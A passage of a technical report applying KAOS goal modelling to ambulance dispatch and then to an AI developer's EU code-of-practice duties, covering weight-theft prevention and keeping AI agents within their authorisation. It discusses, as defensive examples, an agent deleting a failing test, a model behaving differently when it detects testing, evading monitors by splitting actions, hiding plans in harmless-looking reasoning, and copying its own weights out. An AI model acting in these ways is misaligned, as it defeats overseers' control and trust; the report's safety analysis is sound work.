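- Prevent the obstacle. A new goal requires that no ambulance leaves without an order of its own. A member of staff or an automatic system at the station could enforce it.
- Weaken the goal. Instead of requiring every mobilised ambulance to arrive, the goal covers only those that don't break down on the way.
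- Restore the goal. If a crew doesn't respond to an order, the system detects this and allocates another ambulance.
- Mitigate the consequence. The crew that took the order tells the radio operator, who corrects the records.

Analysts can also make an obstacle less frequent, for example by rewarding crews that follow procedure. If an obstacle does little harm, they can tolerate it. The choice depends on cost, likelihood and severity.

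Mitigation can be strong or weak. Strong mitigation preserves a higher goal even though the obstructed goal has failed. If water enters a mine faster than expected, evacuating the miners still prevents them from drowning. Weak mitigation achieves only a reduced version of the original goal, as when someone who can no longer attend a meeting sends an apology.

Weakening one subgoal can make it necessary to strengthen another. Once the arrival goal excludes ambulances that break down, the goal above it no longer follows unless another subgoal requires that every incident gets an ambulance that does not break down before it arrives.

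*Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect with the automatic handbrake. An analyst could weaken the false assumption about the accelerator to say that the engine speeds up only because of the accelerator or the air conditioning. The weaker assumption is true, but it no longer supports the claim that the brake comes off only when the driver wants to set off. In the revised graph, the driver instead presses a button that signals a controller to release the brake, which changes all three subgoals. Alrajeh and colleagues automate such revisions with a program that learns from histories in which the obstacle does and does not occur, then carries the changes through the graph so that each refinement remains complete and consistent.

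A countermeasure is itself a goal and needs a place in the graph. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, call a countermeasure valid if the obstacle does not obstruct it too and the countermeasure helps guarantee some goal above the obstructed one, or an acceptably weakened version of that goal. Evacuating a mine after a pump failure is valid because a broken pump doesn't stop people from leaving. The paper keeps countermeasures separate from the normal goals because exceptions would otherwise clutter each goal and obscure how the system usually works.

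Their theorem states that a valid countermeasure increases the probability of satisfying the higher goal, but the published proof shows only that the probability does not fall. It is guaranteed to rise if the higher goal has some chance of holding when the obstacle occurs. The theorem also compares the original goal with a version that may be weaker. If analysts have weakened the goal, some of the improvement may come from the lower standard, so a higher probability does not by itself show that the system has become safer.

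### Conflicts and boundary conditions

Two goals can each be achievable on their own and still clash in particular circumstances. Goals G1 to Gn conflict if there is a boundary condition B such that:

- {B, G1, ..., Gn, Dom} ⊨ false. The goals cannot all hold when B occurs.
- {B, Dom} ⊭ false. B can occur.

B must also be non-trivial, so an analyst cannot simply define it as the failure of one of the goals.

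Two of the ambulance goals conflict in this way. One requires a free ambulance within 11 minutes of every location at all times, and the other requires a nearby ambulance to set off in response to each urgent call. Suppose a call comes from an area with only one free ambulance in range, and no other will become available in the next few minutes. Sending the ambulance violates the first goal, and holding it back violates the second. On a quiet day both goals hold, so the consistency test for refinements would not detect the problem. A train stopping between platforms is a similar boundary condition for the train doors.

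An obstacle is a conflict with only one goal. If B and G together contradict Dom, then B and Dom entail ¬G, which is the obstruction test. Obstacles and conflicts therefore have similar remedies. The ambulance service could buy more vehicles so that B becomes rare, or weaken the first goal to allow short gaps in coverage. But with several goals, someone also has to decide which goal takes priority, and that decision doesn't follow from the logic.

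Countermeasures can create new conflicts. For example, an automatic barrier that keeps ambulances at the station until they receive an order would conflict with the arrival goal whenever the barrier failed to register a genuine order. Analysts therefore have to check for conflicts again after resolving an obstacle.

### Anti-goals for deliberate attackers

Some obstacles are accidental, such as a traffic jam that delays an ambulance, but others are deliberate. In the 2004 paper *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, van Lamsweerde introduced anti-goals, which are an attacker's goals. The analyst begins by negating a security goal. If the goal is that no outsider learns both a customer's account number and the matching PIN, the anti-goal is that an outsider learns both.

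The analyst then asks who would want this and why, which may reveal a broader anti-goal such as stealing money from the account. By asking how the attacker could achieve it, the analyst finds smaller anti-goals. Refinement stops at actions the attacker can take and at the system weaknesses that make them possible. Each weakness needs a countermeasure, and the analyst can use the same tactics as for other obstacles.

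Thinking from the attacker's side can expose alternatives that a list of faults would miss. A bank might block an account after three wrong PINs, which stops an attacker from trying every PIN on it. The attacker could instead try one common PIN on thousands of accounts without reaching the limit on any of them.

Attackers also adapt, and will often try something else when they meet a new safeguard. Accidental obstacles, such as traffic that delays an ambulance, don't adapt in this way, so past frequencies are a less reliable guide to attacks than to accidents.

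### Goals that hold most of the time

To handle targets such as the ORCON standard of 95% for the 14-minute goal, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde attach two numbers to each goal in their 2013 paper:

- The estimated probability of satisfaction, P(G), takes the possible obstacles into account. It is the share of histories satisfying the goal's starting condition in which the target also follows. Days without emergencies therefore don't improve an ambulance service's score.
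- The required degree of satisfaction, RDS(G), is the lowest acceptable probability. It comes from a standard, a regulation or the people who commissioned the system. An ordinary KAOS goal has a required degree of 1.

The severity of a violation is the shortfall between them:

SV(G) = RDS(G) − P(G)

Suppose that the service allocates an ambulance within one minute in 98% of incidents, and that the ambulance arrives within 13 minutes of allocation in 96%. For a refinement through a milestone, the probability of meeting the parent goal is the product of the two, 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.941. This is below the required 0.95, even though each subgoal exceeds it. With ten milestones, each would have to be reached about 99.5% of the time to keep the parent goal at 95%.

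The multiplication rule treats any missed milestone as a failure of the parent goal. But an ambulance allocated after more than two minutes could still arrive within 14 minutes if the drive is short. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's general formula has terms for such cases, but the simplified rule for milestones omits them.

Their own example starts with the leaf obstacles. It assumes that 20% of mobilised ambulances are in unfamiliar areas, that 10% have navigation devices that don't work, and that 95% of those with both problems get lost. It also assumes that 2% of mobilised ambulances get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Of the ambulances that get lost, 99% arrive late, as do 98% of those stuck in traffic and all of those that break down. These conditional percentages allow for obstacles that obstruct a goal only some of the time.

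| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance gets lost | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.019 |
| A mobilised ambulance is late | 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.005 × 1) | 0.043 |
| A mobilised ambulance arrives in time | 1 − 0.043 | 0.957 |
| A fax or phone call mobilises an ambulance at its station | 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.995 |
| An allocated ambulance is mobilised in time | 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 | 0.989 |
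| An allocated ambulance arrives in time | 0.989 × 0.957 | 0.947 |
| An ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of the report | 0.98 × 0.947 | 0.928 |

The fifth row combines the 60% of allocated ambulances that are at a station with the 40% on the road. The paper prints 0.984 for this row, but its inputs give 0.989, which matches the later results. The design would miss the standard by about 2.2 percentage points.

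The calculation also shows that the service would still just meet the 95% target if traffic jams were the only obstacle in the final stage, or if lost ambulances were. Any two of the three causes of lateness would be enough to make it miss the target. Reviewers who considered these obstacles one at a time would find each acceptable and overlook the overall failure.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also analysed a car-pooling service that had to meet 95% of ride requests. Their model contained 39 goals and 63 leaf obstacles, and the estimated success rate was only 28%. They estimated that drivers would get lost in 6% of cases and stuck in traffic in 10%, but getting lost did more damage because it could spoil both the pick-up and the drop-off. They based the probabilities on their own and their colleagues' experience of car-pooling, so the 28% is a poor forecast for a real service, but it does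 show how small risks can add up.

Cailliau's 2018 thesis addresses the quality of such estimates by letting experts give ranges instead of single numbers and analysts combine several experts' opinions. If one expert puts the chance of a cable failure at 0.3 and another at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.20 and the geometric average is 0.17. The ordinary average works consistently when analysts add the probabilities of separate causes, and the geometric average when they multiply the probabilities of joint causes. Neither works consistently for both operations, so the result depends partly on which average analysts choose.

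The thesis also redefines a goal's satisfaction rate as the lowest probability of meeting the goal from any possible state of the system. If an alarm would sound in time with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the state, the rate is 0.1. This definition is more cautious than the ambulance standard, which counts successes across all calls.

### Independence and Proposition 2

Multiplying the probabilities of two subgoals gives the probability that both are met only if meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the other. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde justify the multiplication with their Proposition 2, that the subgoals of a minimal, complete and consistent refinement are independent.

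The proof is by contradiction. If two subgoals, G1 and G2, are dependent, then by the paper's definition the histories satisfying G1 either all satisfy G2 or all violate it. If they all satisfy G2, G1 alone suffices for the parent goal, so the refinement isn't minimal. If they all violate G2, no history satisfies both subgoals, so the refinement isn't consistent. Both cases contradict the starting assumption that the refinement is minimal and consistent.

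This shows that neither subgoal logically guarantees or excludes the other. The paper then treats this as equivalent to statistical independence, P(G1 | G2) = P(G1), which is a much stronger condition. For example, a person's height doesn't logically determine their weight, but the two are correlated.

The difference can determine whether the goal is met in the ambulance example. Out of 100 incidents, two have a late allocation and four have a slow journey. If these are six different incidents, 94 satisfy both subgoals. If the two late allocations are among the four slow journeys, 96 do. The goal requires 95, so the same two estimates are consistent with either meeting or missing it. Assuming independence gives 94.1, but the tests of a correct refinement don't justify choosing that number over the others.

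In the published example, the figure of 0.995 for mobilisation at a station assumes that fax and phone failures are independent. Proposition 2 doesn't apply to this step because the refinement isn't minimal.

Cailliau's thesis omits the proposition from its discussion of independence and gives an example of two subgoals that are not independent because the same power failure can obstruct both. It also offers a second method of calculation, which traces each goal to its leaf obstacles and counts a shared obstacle once. This method still multiplies the probabilities of different leaf obstacles, so experts have to check whether those obstacles are independent.

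### Monitoring obstacles in a running system

Estimates made during design can be wrong or go out of date. Cailliau therefore extends the method to systems in operation. Software records how often each leaf obstacle occurs and uses the formulas to propagate the observed rates up through the graph. If a high-level goal's satisfaction rate falls below the required rate, the system selects and applies countermeasures that analysts identified in advance, and updates the goal graph.

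If monitoring showed that half the ambulances' navigation devices were failing instead of 10%, and the other figures stayed the same, the probability of arriving within 14 minutes would fall from 0.928 to about 0.86. The service could respond by sending ambulances only to incidents in their own part of the city. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that London had such a policy, abandoned it in the system that failed in 1992 and restored it in the next one. Even if the policy stopped ambulances from getting lost altogether, the estimate would rise only to 0.945, so the service would also have to reduce traffic delays or breakdowns.

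Monitoring requires fast calculations. Cailliau tested the second method on a randomly generated model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles. The full calculation took about 18 seconds. Most of that time was spent working out which combinations of obstacles could defeat the top-level goal, which software can do in advance. Updating the probability with new obstacle rates then took 5 milliseconds.

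The monitor can count only obstacles that analysts have identified and that some KAOS agent can observe. If a cause that nobody listed makes ambulances late, every monitored rate could look normal while the service misses its target. Timing the arrivals would reveal the delays, but only after some patients had waited too long.

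## Worked example: from a legal duty to engineering steps at an AI developer

The KAOS methods used for ambulance dispatching also work on a legal duty, once someone has turned its wording into goals. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice, a developer may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. This example traces that duty to the teams that guard a model's weights and those that train and supervise AI agents.

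### Earlier goal models of regulations

Goal models of regulations date back at least to 2006, when Darimont and Lemoine explained in *Goal-oriented Analysis of Regulations* how to apply goal-oriented requirements engineering to regulations and why the people who draft them might benefit. As part of a project called SAFEE, they modelled the civil aviation security regulation of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering* (2010), they used KAOS to represent objectives taken from the text, treating a regulation as analogous to a requirements document. Other researchers modelled laws in different goal notations, including the Basel II banking rules.

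Laleau and Lemoine's (2006) preface to the *REMO2V'06 International Workshop on Regulations Modelling and their Validation and Verification*, where the aviation paper appeared, lists detecting inconsistencies and identifying missing rules among the workshop's topics. *Adopting a situational requirements engineering approach for the analysis of civil aviation* describes a separate project on Annex 17, ICAO's security standard. It reports that none of the existing techniques could handle the project's specific features, so the researchers designed their own method.

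*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) introduces Reg2Req, a tool that automates part of this work. It finds the clauses in a regulation that contain requirements, derives software requirements from them, and explains each derivation in plain language so that engineers and auditors without legal training can trace a requirement to its source.

For AI developers, the closest precedent is a template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a safety framework for an imaginary developer. The key in its November 2025 version divides the provisions by origin:

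- the AI Act, or the items that the code explicitly says a framework must contain
- the code's more general demand for a high-level description of the developer's risk measures
- California's SB 53
- none of these, which covers example methods, best practices and processes relevant to other parts of the code

The template's labels let a reader see which provisions a law requires and which METR added. These labels are traceability links, but they don't show whether the provisions are enough to achieve the law's purpose. METR does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

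There seems to be no published KAOS model of a frontier developer's legal duties, so the goal graph below was built for this report. The closest published work, *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (2026), applies KAOS to a police system with learned components.

### The root goal and its subgoals

The root of the graph is the purpose of the duty:

Maintain[SystemicRisksAcceptable]: DeveloperProceeds ⇒ RisksAcceptable

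Proceeding means developing a model, placing it on the market or using it. The rule in the code is narrower, because a developer can act only on its own judgement of the risks:

DeveloperProceeds ⇒ RisksJudgedAcceptable

To get from the rule to the root goal, an analyst has to add the goal that risks judged acceptable are in fact acceptable. This is an accuracy goal, like the one the ambulance software needed for its incident forms. Samwald and colleagues support the judgement's accuracy by requiring a safety margin and, in most cases, tests by independent outsiders. The judgement also depends on the developer's safeguards, so the next level of the graph contains goals for them.

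Each link in the graph has one of three labels:

- Entailed: the lower statements logically guarantee the higher one.
- Measured: someone has tested or observed how often the link holds, under known conditions.
- Assumed: nobody has proved the link or measured it well enough to rely on it.

The label on a leaf goal refers to the link between the responsible party's work and that goal.

- Maintain[SystemicRisksAcceptable]. Link from its three subgoals: assumed.
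  - Avoid[ModelWeightsStolen]. Link from its leaf goals: entailed, given two assumptions.
    - Access control: measured
    - Key storage: measured
    - Logging: measured
    - Staff vetting: measured
  - Maintain[AIAgentStaysWithinItsAuthorisation]. Link from its leaf goals: entailed.
    - Permissions: measured
    - The learned model's conduct within its permissions: assumed. Training data, the training signal and pre-release tests support this goal.
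    - Monitoring and incident response, as countermeasures when the conduct goal fails: measured
  - Avoid[OtherSystemicHarm]. Not refined here.

The last subgoal covers use of the model to build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate the public, and any other systemic risk the developer identifies.

The link to the root goal is an assumption because the code requires each risk, as well as the overall risk, to be acceptable. Risks can be tolerable individually but excessive in combination, as the causes of late ambulances were. A developer could turn the link into an entailment by defining "acceptable" to mean that all three subgoals hold, but the code would still require it to justify how these criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable.

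### Preventing theft of the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Commitment 6 of the code therefore requires developers to protect the weights until they publish them or securely delete them. This fits the Avoid pattern exactly:

Avoid[ModelWeightsStolen]: WeightsHeld ⇒ ¬CopyStolen W (WeightsPublished ∨ WeightsDeleted)

The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one that anybody can already download. It requires protection only against the attackers that the developer names in a "Security Goal". These must include a non-state group, which Samwald and colleagues define as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no existing access to the company. The developer must also plan for insiders and any other attackers it expects. CopyStolen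 therefore means a theft by one of these attackers.

To find ways the weights could be stolen, the analyst can build an anti-goal, as van Lamsweerde does for bank accounts. Four routes are fairly obvious, and each leaf goal blocks one of them. An attacker could read the decrypted weights without approval, take an encrypted copy together with its key, copy the weights out through an approved account, or recruit the people who control exports and logging.

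| Leaf goal | Responsible KAOS agent | Operation | Check and evidence | Obstacle and resolution | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control: no unapproved person or program reads decrypted weights | Infrastructure team | Allow a read only from an approved account that passes multi-factor authentication | Testers attempt reads from other accounts; dated reviews of the access list | An attacker takes over an engineer's open session. The team requires fresh authentication for each read. | Measured |
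| Key storage: decryption keys never leave secure chips in the data centre | Key management team | Create and use keys only inside the chips | Testers try to export a key; inventory of chips and keys | Someone keeps a spare key in ordinary storage in case a chip fails. The team keeps spares only in a second secure chip. | Measured |
| Logging: a transfer of weights to an unmanaged device stops before it is complete | Security operations team | Limit the outgoing data rate, raise an alert and cut the connection | Staged thefts of dummy weights; time to alert and time to cut-off | An attacker uses many connections at once. The team applies one limit to their total. | Measured |
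| Staff vetting: only vetted staff can approve exports or change the logging system | Personnel security team | Grant these powers only after a background check | Monthly comparison of role lists with vetting records; results of integrity tests | A vetted employee accepts a bribe. Every export or change needs a second person's approval. | Measured |

The four leaf goals guarantee the parent goal if no other route exists and no two vetted people conspire to let a copy out. The code requires outside security reviews, attack exercises and rewards for reporting flaws, where appropriate. These can reveal a fifth route but can't prove that there isn't one. The refinement also isn't minimal, because an outsider who gets past access control still has to move the file, and the logging system may stop the transfer, an overlap that a security team would want.

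Much of the table follows an appendix to the code, which pairs each security objective with at least one way of achieving it. These pairs are already close to leaf goals and operations, and an analyst can turn them into required conditions. For access control, the operation ReadWeights changes the weights from encrypted in storage to decrypted in memory. Two required preconditions are that the account has approval and that the memory is non-persistent, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off. The operation WithdrawAccess has a trigger because the code requires developers to check access permissions at least every six months, and an account that nobody has renewed by then must lose its access.

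The logging goal depends on timing. Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes and the outgoing limit is 10 megabytes per second. A full copy would take about 56 hours. If the security team raises an alert within one hour and cuts the connection within three more, the thief gets about 7% of the weights. With 20 connections, each at the limit, the thief would have all the weights in under three hours, before the team cut the connections. The leaf goal is therefore achievable only if the limit applies to all connections combined.

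All four teams can observe and control what their leaf goals refer to. For example, the infrastructure team writes the rule that approves or refuses a read, and a reviewer can check that rule line by line. Staff honesty remains an assumption, but because a read requires two approvals, one dishonest person cannot approve it alone.

AI agents complicate this branch. The code lists AI models as possible insider threats, such as a model that copies its own weights out of the company. A background check can't vet an AI agent, so Samwald and colleagues require developers to confine models in sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). If a developer also lets AI agents maintain its logging software, preventing theft will depend partly on keeping those agents within their authorisation. The developer can remove this dependency by having a person review every change the agents make to the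 software.

### Two ways to protect weights in use

A model can't run on encrypted weights in the ordinary way, so the weights are most exposed while it is running. The code's standard answer, where appropriate, is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip decrypts the weights and keeps them hidden from other software. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in its report to the AI Office. In KAOS terms, this is an OR-refinement:

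- Confidential computing. The chip decrypts the weights only inside its protected area, and it receives the key only after proving which software it is running. The developer assumes that the chip has no exploitable flaw.
- An isolated cluster. The machines have no connection to outside networks, and two people must be present whenever anyone enters the room. The developer assumes that no hidden connection exists.

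The developer can use soft goals to choose between an isolated cluster and confidential computing. An isolated cluster relies on simpler technology, but it can't serve customers over the internet, so it would mainly suit a model still in development. Confidential computing can protect a model in everyday use if the developer has suitable chips. The developer could use the cluster before release and confidential computing afterwards, but it would then need a separate argument for each period.

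### Keeping an AI agent within its authorisation

The code does not use the phrase "stays within its authorisation". The goal comes from one of the risks that every developer must assess, namely that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For an AI agent that works through tools, part of preventing this is ensuring that it takes only the actions that people have authorised:

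Maintain[AIAgentStaysWithinItsAuthorisation]: AgentActs(a) ⇒ Authorised(a)

Someone has to define Authorised(a). The model specification, the subject of GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, guides conduct but doesn't list authorised actions, because these also depend on the task the user sets.

An action can be technically possible without being authorised. Suppose that a programmer asks an AI agent to correct a program that fails one of its tests. The agent has permission to edit every file in the project. It could correct the program, or it could delete the test, and both actions use the same permission. The goal therefore splits into two leaf goals:

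- ¬Permitted(a) ⇒ ¬AgentActs(a). The platform blocks anything outside the agent's permissions.
- (AgentActs(a) ∧ Permitted(a)) ⇒ Authorised(a). Within its permissions, the agent takes only authorised actions.

If the agent takes an action, the first rule implies that the action is permitted, and the second implies that it is authorised. This proves the link without using any domain properties. The platform team can take responsibility for the permissions, but only the learned model can carry out the second leaf goal, because the model chooses between correcting the program and deleting the test.

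The table below includes the work that supports the model's conduct and the countermeasures for when it fails. Many of the operations come from the August 2025 version of the template, where METR lists safeguards for a model able to sabotage its developer's safety work.

| Leaf goal or supporting step | Responsible KAOS agent | Operation | Check and evidence | Obstacle and resolution | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
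| Permissions: the agent takes no action outside its permissions | Platform team | Give each task the fewest permissions it needs and block everything else | Testers attempt forbidden actions; logs of blocked requests | A permitted tool can carry out a forbidden action. The team runs the tool under the same restrictions. | Measured |
| Conduct: the agent uses its permissions only for authorised actions | Learned model | Choose each action | Test results and records of use | The agent deletes a failing test. The platform team makes test files read-only for this task. | Assumed |
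| Training data: the data contains no examples of the kinds the developer has excluded | Data team | Filter the data before training | Reviewers read random samples; error rate of the filter | The filter misses a new kind of example. The team updates the filter and retrains the model. | Measured for the data, assumed for conduct |
| Training signal: no unauthorised action earns a reward in training | Training team | Grade how the agent completed a task as well as the result | Reviewers read the highest-scoring attempts; share that include an unauthorised action | The grader checks only whether the tests pass, so deleting a test earns a reward. The team gives the grader its own copy of the tests. | Measured for the signal, assumed for conduct |
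| Pre-release tests: the rate of unauthorised actions stays below a set limit | Evaluation team | Run the agent on realistic tasks | Number of failures; random samples of complete runs | The model detects that it is in a test and behaves differently. The team makes the tests more like real use. | Measured in tests, assumed in use |
| Monitoring: an unauthorised action stops before it causes lasting damage | Monitoring team | Scan the agent's reasoning and actions, pause it and ask a person to decide | Planted unauthorised actions; share caught and time taken | The agent spreads an action over many small steps. The team reviews whole tasks as well as single steps. | Measured |
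| Incident response: the team limits the harm and reports it on time | Incident team | Remove permissions, restore files and send the report | Drills; times of each step | Nobody tells the team about the harm. The team also searches outside sources. | Measured |

Training data, the training signal and tests fail the completeness test as subgoals because together they don't guarantee the agent's conduct. Suppose that the training data contains no example of an agent deleting a test, the training signal has never rewarded doing so, and the agent has passed every pre-release test. The agent could still delete a failing test on a customer's project without contradicting any of these facts. The analyst could complete the refinement by adding the hypothesis that a model trained and tested in this way will act in use as it did in the tests. But nobody has proved this hypothesis, and features of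 training itself make it hard to prove.

Tests still provide useful evidence. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test tasks without an unauthorised action, the evaluation team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, provided that real tasks resemble the test tasks and the model behaves the same way in both. At one million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 unauthorised actions a day. If monitoring stopped 95% of them, 50 a day would remain. That figure could be too low if the monitor tends to miss the same kinds of action as the tests, for example because both rely on similar AI systems.

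Samwald and colleagues recognise the problem with both provisos. They require evaluations that are valid outside the test environment and techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. These measures strengthen the evidence for the hypothesis but don't prove it.

The developer can also narrow the conduct goal. If test files are read-only, the agent can't delete them, and the platform team becomes responsible for that part of the goal. But the agent then can't do tasks that require updating tests. Every useful permission leaves some choice to the model. Requiring a second AI agent to approve an action is weaker than requiring two people to approve an export, because two copies of the same model can share a flaw.

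Monitoring supports different goals depending on when it acts. If it blocks an action in advance, the authorisation goal still holds. If it finds a deleted test afterwards, that goal has already failed, and restoring the file only helps keep the overall risk acceptable. METR therefore combines automated monitoring with human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

Training can also interfere with monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of an unauthorised plan. If the training team rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning without changing what it does. METR advises developers to avoid this. In KAOS terms, the monitoring goal adds a condition to the training team's work, and this link between the two teams belongs in the graph. The code requires developers to report such limitations,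 and gives the example that training on examples of bad behaviour might make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

The incident team has deadlines that an analyst can write directly as Achieve goals. The developer must send an initial report within two days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. For a breach:

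DeveloperAwareOfBreach ⇒ ◊≤5days InitialReportSent

The period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, because it can't report an event it hasn't noticed. A developer that monitors its models badly could therefore fail to notice a breach without missing a deadline. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

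### Testing time and the release date

The evaluation team's goal conflicts with the commercial goal of releasing a model on time. According to Samwald and colleagues, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. An analyst might write the two goals as:

- Release(v) ⇒ TestedFor20Days(v). The version that the developer releases has had 20 business days of testing.
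- LaunchDateAnnounced ⇒ ReleasedByLaunchDate. The developer keeps to the date it has announced.

Both goals hold unless the developer changes the model fewer than 20 business days before the launch, which is the boundary condition. Suppose the launch is on day 25. If the evaluation team finds a serious flaw on day 15 and the training team delivers a corrected version on day 18, only seven days remain to test it. Careful testing makes this conflict more likely, because each flaw the team finds may lead to another version.

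The developer could postpone the launch, release an older version that has passed its tests, or restrict the testing goal so that the team repeats only the tests that the change could affect. The code permits the last option if the earlier results are still appropriate. The 20-day period is an example rather than a fixed minimum, so the developer can argue for a shorter one, but it must still judge the risks acceptable before release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

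Someone still has to decide whether a shorter test is good enough. In KAOS, analysts avoid assigning a goal to an agent whose wishes conflict with it, and the code contains a similar safeguard. A developer meets its duty to allocate responsibility if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors risk management isn't also responsible for research or products. A head of product could therefore argue for the launch date, but another executive would supervise the risk assessment.

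The two branches of the graph also conflict over access. Thorough evaluators may need to inspect a model's internal calculations or use a version with few safeguards, while security teams want as few people as possible to have such access. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give evaluators adequate access and to guard against the extra risk. A developer might let evaluators work on its premises so they can examine the model without taking a copy away.

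### Updating the argument when an assumption fails

The assumed links in the graph supply the conditions that a developer must report to the AI Office as undermining its case for acceptable risk. For each one, the developer can say what would count as a warning:

- The three subgoals keep the overall risk acceptable. A newly identified systemic risk would undermine this, as would several small risks that add up to a large one.
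- The list of routes to the weights is complete. A theft at another company by a different route would show that it isn't.
- No two vetted people conspire. An export that two people approved without a business reason would call this into question.
- The model acts in use as it did in tests. A higher rate of unauthorised actions in use than in tests would contradict this.

If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update its report. Suppose that monitoring finds unauthorised actions in 0.4% of real tasks, when tests indicated less than 0.1%. An engineer can trace the effect from the conduct goal up to the authorisation goal and then to the root. The argument about theft is unaffected unless AI agents work on the systems that protect the weights. The developer could withdraw some permissions while the evaluation team investigates, so that fewer cases depend on the model's conduct.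 This example does not show whether developers' published documents are detailed enough for an outsider to trace the same links.

An agent also needs to be tested again before it receives new permissions, because passing tests with access to a code editor doesn't establish how it would behave with access to a company's payment system. In the template, METR schedules lighter tests at several points, including each doubling of effective computing power and before a model receives new tools. In KAOS terms, a completed test becomes a required precondition of the operation that grants a tool.

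The legal wording may change too. A statement from the drafting chairs and vice-chairs, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recommends regular reviews, for example every two years. If a revised code required access checks every three months instead of every six, the infrastructure team would change the trigger on one operation. But a fixed numerical limit on acceptable risk would change the root goal, and the developer would have to re-examine every refinement below it.

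## Conceptual argument: assumptions that a learned model does not meet

In the worked graph, the developer could measure how well the platform blocks an AI agent's forbidden actions, but could only assume that training makes the agent behave well within its permissions. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), two researchers at TU Wien, had made a similar distinction years earlier in *Superintelligence Safety*. They treated controlling a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, as a requirements problem. They compared a careless instruction to such a system with King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

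Kaindl and Ferdigg took two families of control methods from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it to approved channels or shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Motivation selection shapes what the system pursues, for example by building in rules or limiting its ambitions. They expected existing requirements methods to cope with capability control, because engineers can write the limits as ordinary constraints, but expected motivation selection to be much harder.

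Their doubt comes from the way the field defines its problem. In a version by Jureta and colleagues, an engineer starts with domain assumptions K, goals G, quality constraints and soft goals Q, and preferences A, and looks for plans P such that:

K, P |~ G, Q, A

The symbol |~ is weaker than ⊨ and means that the conclusion normally follows, but new information can overturn it. The goals in G belong to the people who want the system. The formula has no term for the system's own objectives, although Kaindl and Ferdigg assume that a superintelligence would form new ones while it runs. They call for a theory that covers both people's goals and the system's objectives and keeps them aligned, but they don't provide one.

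The gap exists even without a superintelligence, because any learned model may have an objective that differs from the goals people set for it, and D, S ⊨ R has no term for that objective. Six assumptions behind KAOS are open to doubt when the system is a learned model, though the method's defenders have a reply to each.

### Someone can define when a goal is met

A behavioural goal needs a clear test of whether it has been met. The worked graph used RisksAcceptable and Authorised(a) as if everyone agreed on what they covered.

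*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, but acknowledges that it is hard to specify what such a guarantee should cover. Its example is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so defining harm would require a very detailed description of that world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm.

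Kaindl and Ferdigg separate ambiguity from incompleteness. A formula in formal logic is less ambiguous than a sentence, but someone still has to define what its terms refer to, such as what counts as a paperclip. Kaindl and Ferdigg see no general solution to incompleteness.

Much simpler systems have this problem too. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector project for classifying citizens' comments over 15 months and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the project had formalised only 40%. The paper also notes that developers of learned systems rarely know in advance what level of quality to require. However, the project may have been able to write down the remaining requirements, so the 40% figure is better evidence of working habits than of the limits of definition.

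In defence of KAOS, the method doesn't require every aim to be precise. Soft goals cover matters of degree, and analysts can put a number on "rarely harmful" by setting a required degree of satisfaction. They can also define an aim at a level of the system where that is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can formalise safety for a whole autonomous vehicle even when they can't formalise what it means for its vision software to recognise an object correctly. Analysts can also use a condition that is stricter than necessary but easy to check, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens.

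These replies work best for narrow harms. If a developer requires that fewer than one answer in 10,000 be harmful, someone still has to judge which answers are harmful, and the link between this rate and an acceptable overall risk is another assumption.

### The domain has a boundary

Most proofs in KAOS use domain properties, so analysts have to know where the system will operate. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, downstream safety. They use upstream safety for the work that developers of general-purpose models do on the model itself, mostly by testing its capabilities, before anyone has settled what it will be used for.

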